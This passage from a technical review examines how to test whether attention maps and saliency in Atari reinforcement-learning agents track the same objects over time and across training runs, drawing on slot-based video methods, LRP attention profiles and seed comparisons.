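Region-sensitive Rainbow may not be able to produce a frozen map. Its 1 × 1 convolutions apply the same weights to every cell and receive no coordinates, so two cells with the same feature vector get the same score wherever they are. On a blank screen with a few moving sprites, the map couldn't score one empty interior cell higher than another.

Padding at the edge of the screen reveals where some cells are. The padded input has a one-pixel border, but the first convolution's 20 positions stop just short of it on the right and at the bottom, so only the 13 cells in the top row and left column have padding in their receptive fields. Padding is normally zero, the same value as a black pixel, so it adds little information in a game with black edges.

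Fixed scenery is a much better clue to location. A 36 × 36 pixel patch containing Enduro's scoreboard looks different from every other patch on the screen, as do many patches of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. A filter that responds to such scenery will respond in the same place throughout the game. The module can therefore encode a place indirectly by detecting what is always there, so a frozen map remains possible in any game with distinctive scenery.

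Shifting the whole picture by 8 pixels can distinguish between the two explanations, because a peak should move by one cell if it depends on scenery and stay in place if it depends on the border.

Mott and colleagues' agent can keep its attention on one location more directly, because its keys include an encoding of position. This might explain why the attention maps in George's reimplementation were so static, but George did not separate the effects of content and position.

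### Masks that preserve an agent's behaviour

Shi and colleagues did measure something over time, though not whether a map keeps its object. They trained a separate network to produce a mask for each of the four frames in an agent's input. Each pixel of the mask has a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies the corresponding pixel of the frame. The agents played Atari games and learned by PPO, and they stayed fixed while the mask network learned to minimise

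$$\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(g_t \odot s_t), \pi(s_t)\big) + \alpha\,\lVert v(g_t \odot s_t) - v(s_t) \rVert_2 \Big) - \beta \sum_t \lVert 1 - g_t \rVert_1$$

Here s_t is the stack of frames and g_t is the mask. The first sum penalises any change in the policy π or the value estimate v when the agent sees only the masked frames. $\mathcal{L}$ is a distance between two sets of action probabilities. The second sum favours masks that hide as much as possible. The training data came from 10,000 episodes of 64 steps.

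In Enduro, the masks mark cars most strongly in the newest two frames and more faintly in the older ones. Shi and colleagues also trained new agents that saw only the pixels a method had highlighted, and averaged their scores over five runs:

| Source of the highlighted pixels | Enduro | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Mask network | 2,903 | 2,517 |
| SARFA (a perturbation method) | 2,369 | 2,085 |
| Blurring | 1,741 | 1,830 |
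| Gradients | 819 | 836 |

To test the masks over long stretches of play, the researchers let an agent play from the same starting point with and without them. They compared total rewards, action probabilities and value estimates between the two games. They also added up the errors in the first sum above, without discounting. Masks from two alternative training methods preserved the rewards as well as theirs did, but theirs kept the action probabilities and value estimates closer to the original. These results are averages over seven episodes.

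All four measures concern the agent's behaviour. A mask could mark a different car at every step and still score perfectly, as long as the agent acted and valued the screen as before. The training error adds up separate terms for each moment, and none directly rewards a mask for marking the same car as it did a moment earlier. The mask network is also outside the agent, so even a perfectly steady mask would not show that any unit inside the agent is steady.

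### How video research scores a kept identity

Research on object-centric networks comes closer to providing the missing measurement. These networks describe an image with a small set of vectors called slots, which compete for parts of the image so that each slot ideally represents one object. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues, 2024) defines temporal consistency as keeping an object in the same slot throughout a video.

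The usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The plain Rand index is the share of pixel pairs on which the network's grouping agrees with the true one, either by putting both pixels in one group or by separating them. The adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]}$$

A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random grouping scores 0 on average. Papers often multiply the score by 100. A variant called FG-ARI leaves out the background.

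The score depends on whether researchers evaluate each frame separately or pool the pixels of the whole video. Suppose two objects have 50 pixels each in both of two frames, and two slots separate them perfectly but swap objects between the frames. Each frame scores 1 on its own, but pooling the frames gives −0.005, no better than chance, because each slot then contains half of each object's pixels.

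Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, found the same gap in real videos. They compared SlotContrast, the method of Manasyan and colleagues, with a network that finds the objects in every frame from scratch. These are the ARI scores (× 100), averaged over three seeds:

| Method | Frames scored separately | Whole video |
|---|---|---|
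| Each frame from scratch | 41.7 | 12.1 |
| SlotContrast | 41.9 | 32.1 |

The two methods are indistinguishable on single frames, but one tracks objects far better over time. Likewise, stills in which every attention map cleanly highlights an object are weak evidence that each map stays on the same object from frame to frame.

Some networks are trained explicitly for consistency. SlotContrast trains each slot to resemble its own state in the previous frame and differ from other slots. Manasyan and colleagues point out that if slots were compared only within one video, they could meet this objective by exaggerating their initial differences, regardless of the video's content. This would be the counterpart of a frozen attention map. SlotContrast therefore also contrasts slots across videos, using the same initial slots for every video. On YouTube videos, it raised the whole-video FG-ARI to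 38.0, from 31.2 for the best earlier method they tested.

*Object-Centric Temporal Consistency via Conditional Autoregressive Inductive Biases* (2024) describes a more literal approach, which penalises differences between a slot's attention maps in consecutive frames. On its own, this penalty would favour a map that stays still over one that follows a fast object. For the same reason, similarity between consecutive maps is a poor test of tracking in a game.

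Li and colleagues also measured how often a slot's best match in the previous frame was the same slot. When the network passed its slots from frame to frame, this happened every time, but its ARI over the whole video was only 33.0. Part of the shortfall comes from imperfect outlines, since ARI is only about 42 even for single frames. A slot can also drift gradually from one object to another while resembling itself at each step, so stability between consecutive frames doesn't guarantee that a slot keeps following the same object.

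Hidden objects cause a particular kind of error. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, describe a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot has to attach to something visible, so it drifts to the hull, and a different slot picks up the kayaker afterwards. Trackers call this an identity switch. Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is an activation score α between 0 and 1 for each slot:

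$$s_t = \alpha_t\,\tilde{s}_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,s_{t-1}$$

The slot's new state s_t is a mix of its old state and its proposed update s̃_t, weighted by α. When α is near 0, the slot keeps its description of the hidden object, and the network leaves the object out of the reconstructed frame. Besides FG-ARI, the evaluation includes two object-tracking scores, IDF1 and HOTA, which penalise a network for losing or swapping object identities even if it outlines every object well.

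Region-sensitive Rainbow is less exposed to some of these failures. Each map has its own filter, which stays fixed after training, so the maps can't swap roles at random as slots can. A map also can't gradually lose information about a hidden object, because it has no memory beyond its four input frames. But a softmax map must place a total weight of 1 somewhere even when its object is out of sight, as the second map did in Enduro's smog, whereas a sigmoid map can have near-zero weight everywhere. A fair test would score frames with hidden objects separately and record whether the map returns to the object when it reappears.

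Tracking scores are also stricter than the share on a class, because they count an identity switch when a map moves from one car to another, even though the map is still on the class "cars". The two standards are the same for a player map, since there is only one player. If a map follows cars, the researcher has to decide in advance whether the claim is about one car or cars in general.

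## When detectors form in training, and whether they recur across runs

A feature map that follows the player through a whole game may have followed something else earlier in training, and it may not appear in a second training run. To check, researchers need copies of the network saved at intervals during training, and several networks trained from different seeds.

### Early snapshots

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* compares copies of actor-critic agents saved ten million training frames apart. In Breakout, the saliency maps of the early copies have no clear focus. Later, the policy depends mostly on the ball and paddle, while the value estimate depends mostly on the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the bricks. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents depend on the shield in front of their ship, while fully trained ones pick out targets. These findings are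 impressions from the saliency maps of a few frames.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) measured how the saliency of objects in Breakout changed as DQN agents trained, over six training runs. They divided the average saliency of an object's pixels by the average over the whole screen, so a value of 5 means the object's pixels matter five times as much as the average pixel. The ball became salient first, then the paddle, and finally the corners of the playing field, where the agents had learned to dig tunnels.

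Objects can also become less salient during training. After long training on Video Pinball, a DQN's saliency maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer marked the flippers. The agent had learned to steer the ball by nudging the table, so it didn't need the flippers. A detector that helps early in training could fade in the same way once the agent's strategy changes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

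Lapuschkin and colleagues made these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Unlike a gradient, LRP takes the output that the network actually produced and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, and so on to the pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is what neuron i in the layer below contributed to j's activation, normally i's activation times the weight between them. The sum in the denominator covers all the neurons that feed into j. Each neuron therefore passes on all of its relevance, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

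The version of LRP that researchers have used for Atari agents counts only positive contributions, so its map can miss an object that mainly suppresses activity. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and receives 3 from a unit that responds to the ball, 1 from a paddle unit and −1 from a brick unit. The ball unit gets 6 × 3/4 = 4.5, the paddle unit gets 1.5, and the brick unit gets nothing, even though it lowered the neuron's activation.

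The first layer needs a different rule because a black pixel has the value 0 and would otherwise receive no relevance. In that layer, the method divides relevance in proportion to the squares of the filter's weights. This split doesn't depend on the pixel values, so some of a ball's relevance lands on the background next to it.

### From relevance to an attention profile

Beylier and colleagues use LRP to calculate an attention profile, which gives the amount of relevance that falls on each labelled object. The calculation takes two passes through the network. The first finds how relevant each of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer is to the output, and keeps the smallest set that accounts for at least 90% of the total. The second starts from one of these neurons at a time, gives it a relevance of 1, and spreads this down to the pixels. The profile value of an object o is

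$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

X is the set of inputs, S is the set of neurons kept for input x, and P_o is the set of pixels that belong to the object. R_k is neuron k's relevance to the output, and R_p^(k) is pixel p's relevance to neuron k. Here is an invented example with one input and two neurons:

| | Relevance to the output | Ball | Paddle | Bricks |
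|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Profile | | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The ball's value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. Neuron A looks like a ball detector and neuron B like a brick detector, but the profile doesn't show this, because two neurons that each divided their relevance 0.52, 0.14 and 0.34 would give the same profile. For a given input, LRP passes relevance down in fixed proportions, so with every neuron included, the profile would be the LRP map of the output, summed by object. The profile describes the agent as a whole and can't identify a detector inside it.

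The profile also favours large objects, because it adds up relevance over their pixels. A ball of 4 pixels with a relevance of 0.05 each gets 0.20, while a wall of 400 pixels with 0.001 each gets 0.40. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, the ball's share of relevance was already substantially higher before training began.

Using the same inputs for every agent makes comparisons more reliable. The shared set has 50 inputs per game, taken from games played by ten untrained and ten trained agents. All of these agents used A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, so the set may include positions that agents trained in other ways rarely reach. In Breakout, using fresh inputs at each measurement showed the same overall development, although the amounts on the ball and bricks differed at some points for the study's two Q-learning algorithms.

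### Four algorithms and a wall of bricks

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The algorithms were A2C and PPO, which are actor-critic methods, and DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns. All the agents had the same convolutional layers and hidden layer of 512 neurons.

At first, the four algorithms developed in much the same way. In Breakout, attention shifted from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle before the agents' scores noticeably improved. This order makes sense because an agent has to locate the ball before it can learn where to put the paddle.

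The attention of DQN and QR-DQN agents then shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of it, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. DQN's attention to the bricks rose early, around when its score levelled off at about 200 points. QR-DQN reached about 400, as did A2C and PPO, so heavy attention to the bricks doesn't by itself prevent a high score.

To test whether the agents relied on the bricks, the team changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in score:

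$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

A fall from 400 points to 20 would give a value of −0.95. During training, the value stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO but approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, which means those agents could hardly play. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four.

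This is much better evidence of use than the profile alone, because it measures play and includes a control. It is also evidence against a general brick detector in the two Q-learning agents. The recoloured bricks kept their shape and position, and differed only in brightness after the program converted the screen to grey. Features that recognised bricks as such should have been less affected by the change.

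The replay buffer explains part of the divergence. DQN and QR-DQN learn from past transitions stored in this buffer, while A2C and PPO learn from recent play. Beylier and colleagues suspected that a large buffer keeps replaying rare but informative arrangements of bricks. They trained three agents with each of four buffer sizes, from 100 to a million transitions. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

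The buffer experiment also suggests that the type of output can't fully explain a DQN's attention to the bricks. A DQN outputs Q-values, which depend on how much reward is left to collect, and in Breakout that depends on the remaining bricks. Some of the attention could therefore come from predicting value rather than choosing moves. But agents with small buffers also output Q-values, and their attention to the bricks was close to that of A2C and PPO.

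The final profiles differed by algorithm in all four games. Beylier and colleagues ranked the distances between all pairs of agents' profiles and compared pairs from the same algorithm with pairs from different ones. The resulting statistic, R, is 0 if the algorithm makes no difference and 1 if every same-algorithm pair is closer than every mixed pair. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The algorithms also had different settings, which may account for part of the difference. PPO, for example, had a discount factor of 0.98 and the others 0.99.

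Three other saliency methods reproduced the main results, including the two Q-learning algorithms' emphasis on bricks, but the amounts varied. One method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares a DQN with a curious agent, which also gets a reward for reaching states it failed to predict. Both trained for a million steps on ten levels of CoinRun. Pandev made saliency maps at five points in training, mainly with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a convolutional layer to produce a coarse heat map. The curious agent's maps gradually settled on platform edges and collectibles, while the DQN's stayed diffuse and often highlighted the wrong places.

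This comparison is weak evidence. It covers one game, reports no repeated seeds, and relies on judging the pictures by eye. The DQN's reward also stayed low and flat, so its maps may reflect a failure to learn rather than the algorithm. In Pandev's table, the DQN's maps cover the smallest part of the screen, 28.1% against 37.6% for the curious agent, which is hard to reconcile with calling them diffuse.

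### Two balls and one paddle

Atari games give researchers little control over what an agent has reason to notice. For *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) therefore built three versions of Pong, which the later study reused. The first is ordinary Pong, and the second adds an extra ball that brings no reward. In the third, the agent gains a point for hitting the extra ball and loses one for missing it. All the agents learned with A2C.

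In the later study, Beylier and colleagues followed ten agents per version through training. The agents' attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle and last to their own paddle. The shift to their own paddle coincided with the rise in performance. Attention may reach the opponent's paddle first because the program keeps that paddle level with the main ball, which gives the network a second, larger cue to the ball's height.

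The study compared 50 agents per version at the end of training. Agents whose extra ball earned no points attended mostly to the main ball and somewhat to the extra one. Agents that earned points from the extra ball attended more to it than to the main one. The two groups' profiles were almost completely separate (R = 0.97).

They then tested 20 agents per version in 100 situations where both balls reached the agent's side at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. The agents most often hit the ball they had given more attention. Agents trained with the worthless ball sometimes went for it, which was consistent with the attention they still gave it.

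The agents may still have paid some attention to the worthless ball because it looks so similar to the other one in their input. One ball is light grey on screen and the other is yellow, but the agents receive greyscale frames. The standard conversion gives the two balls brightness values of about 236 and 226 out of 255, so a filter that responds to one will tend to respond to the other. This similarity also makes one of the study's controls weaker than it seems. Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with the balls' colours swapped and found the same pattern of attention, but the swap barely changed the network's input.

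The 2024 study also measures single neurons, which the later profile does not. For each input, it counts a neuron towards a combination of objects if each of them gets more than a quarter of the relevance of the neuron's top object, and all other objects get none. This measure averages relevance over each object's pixels, so large objects have less of an advantage. Most of the relevant neurons responded to balls alone, to balls and the agent's paddle, or to balls and the opponent's paddle.

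This suggests that many neurons in the last hidden layer combine objects, which is useful for deciding where to move a paddle. It doesn't establish that the balls-only neurons are ball detectors, because the measure averages over inputs, and a neuron could count as balls-only on one screen and as ball-and-paddle on the next.

### How similar are agents from different seeds?

Agents trained from different seeds can have similar profiles but behave differently. In the 2024 study, Beylier and colleagues tested the 50 agents trained with two rewarding balls, all of which had the same architecture, algorithm and rewards. They repeated the choice between balls for every combination of displayed scores, and found that the scores affected agents' choices in different ways. In a game that ended at 41, one group mostly hit the main ball until its own score approached 40, then tended to switch to the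 extra ball. In another group, the choice depended on whether the opponent's score was above or below 10.

The highest published figure for agreement between runs comes from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They trained five PPO agents with different seeds on each of six Atari games and made saliency maps of 100 screens per game by blurring one spot at a time. Comparing the maps for all ten pairs of agents in each game gave 6,000 correlations, which averaged 0.924.

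Part of this agreement comes from the plain black areas of the screens. Blurring them changes nothing, so every network has zero saliency there. Suppose 20 of 256 tested spots contain something, and two agents' saliency values at those spots are unrelated, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The two maps would still have a correlation of about 0.79, because both are zero at the other 236 spots.

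Some of the agreement may not depend on training either. The maps of untrained networks already correlated at 0.170 with a model of where people look in these games, and training raised the correlation to 0.320. One of the six games is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agents never scored a point. A better test of what training adds would compare the 0.924 correlation with the correlation between untrained networks that have different seeds.

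The agreement also holds only for agents with the same settings. When Guo and colleagues changed the discount factor, the maps changed. In Breakout, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 depended mainly on the ball, while those with 0.9999 depended on the numbers at the top of the screen. In Seaquest, agents with 0.9 responded to an approaching enemy, while those with higher values were more sensitive to the oxygen bar. Two teams using different discount factors could therefore find different detectors in the same game without either making a mistake.

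### Matching maps between runs

None of this shows whether an agent with two attention maps would give them the same roles in each run. The agents in Guo and colleagues' study had no attention module, and their saliency maps show what affects the policy as a whole. Because region-sensitive Rainbow's Q-values depend only on the sum of its attention maps, a run with specialised attention maps and a run with blended ones could have identical saliency maps.

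Researchers need to compare the maps themselves. Since the numbering of the maps is arbitrary in each run, a fair comparison starts by matching them:

1. Run both agents' networks on the same screens, taken from games by several agents, and record each map's weights.
2. Subtract each cell's average weight over all the screens. Otherwise, two maps could match merely because both favour the middle of the screen.
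3. Correlate every map from the first run with every map from the second.
4. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

In symbols, if C_{n,m} is the correlation between map n of the first run and map m of the second, the last step looks for the pairing π that gives

$$\max_\pi \sum_{n=1}^{N} C_{n,\pi(n)}$$

With two maps, there are only two possible pairings. Suppose these are the correlations:

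| | Second run, map 1 | Second run, map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, map 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| First run, map 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Pairing the maps by number gives an average correlation of (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, which would suggest that the runs have little in common. The crossed pairing gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. The gap of 0.50 suggests that the runs also divide roles between their maps in a similar way. If the second run had two identical maps, the correlations within each row would be equal and both pairings would have the same average. A high average with no gap would mean that the agents in both runs attend to similar things but don't share a division of roles.

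Choosing the best pairing also raises the correlations by chance, and this effect grows with the number of maps. Four maps allow 24 pairings, and eight allow 40,320. Researchers can reduce the effect by choosing the pairing on half of the screens and calculating the correlations on the other half. They should also repeat the procedure on untrained networks as a baseline.

A one-to-one match can fail even when both runs detect the same things. One run might have a single map for the player and the score, while another has a separate map for each. The full table of correlations would show this, because one map in the first run would correlate with two in the other. A match also doesn't identify what the maps follow, so each run's maps still need a separate check against object labels.

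The number of runs also limits the conclusion. If a player map appeared in five out of five runs, the true rate could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten out of ten runs, that lower limit would be 74%.

Within one run, the maps don't need to be matched between saved copies of the network, because each map keeps its own filter throughout training. Researchers could save the network at intervals and calculate the mutual information between map and object class for each copy, which would show when the two maps begin to follow different things. If softmax widens small initial differences, as its equations suggest, the mutual information should tend to rise during training, and rise less in agents that use a sigmoid.
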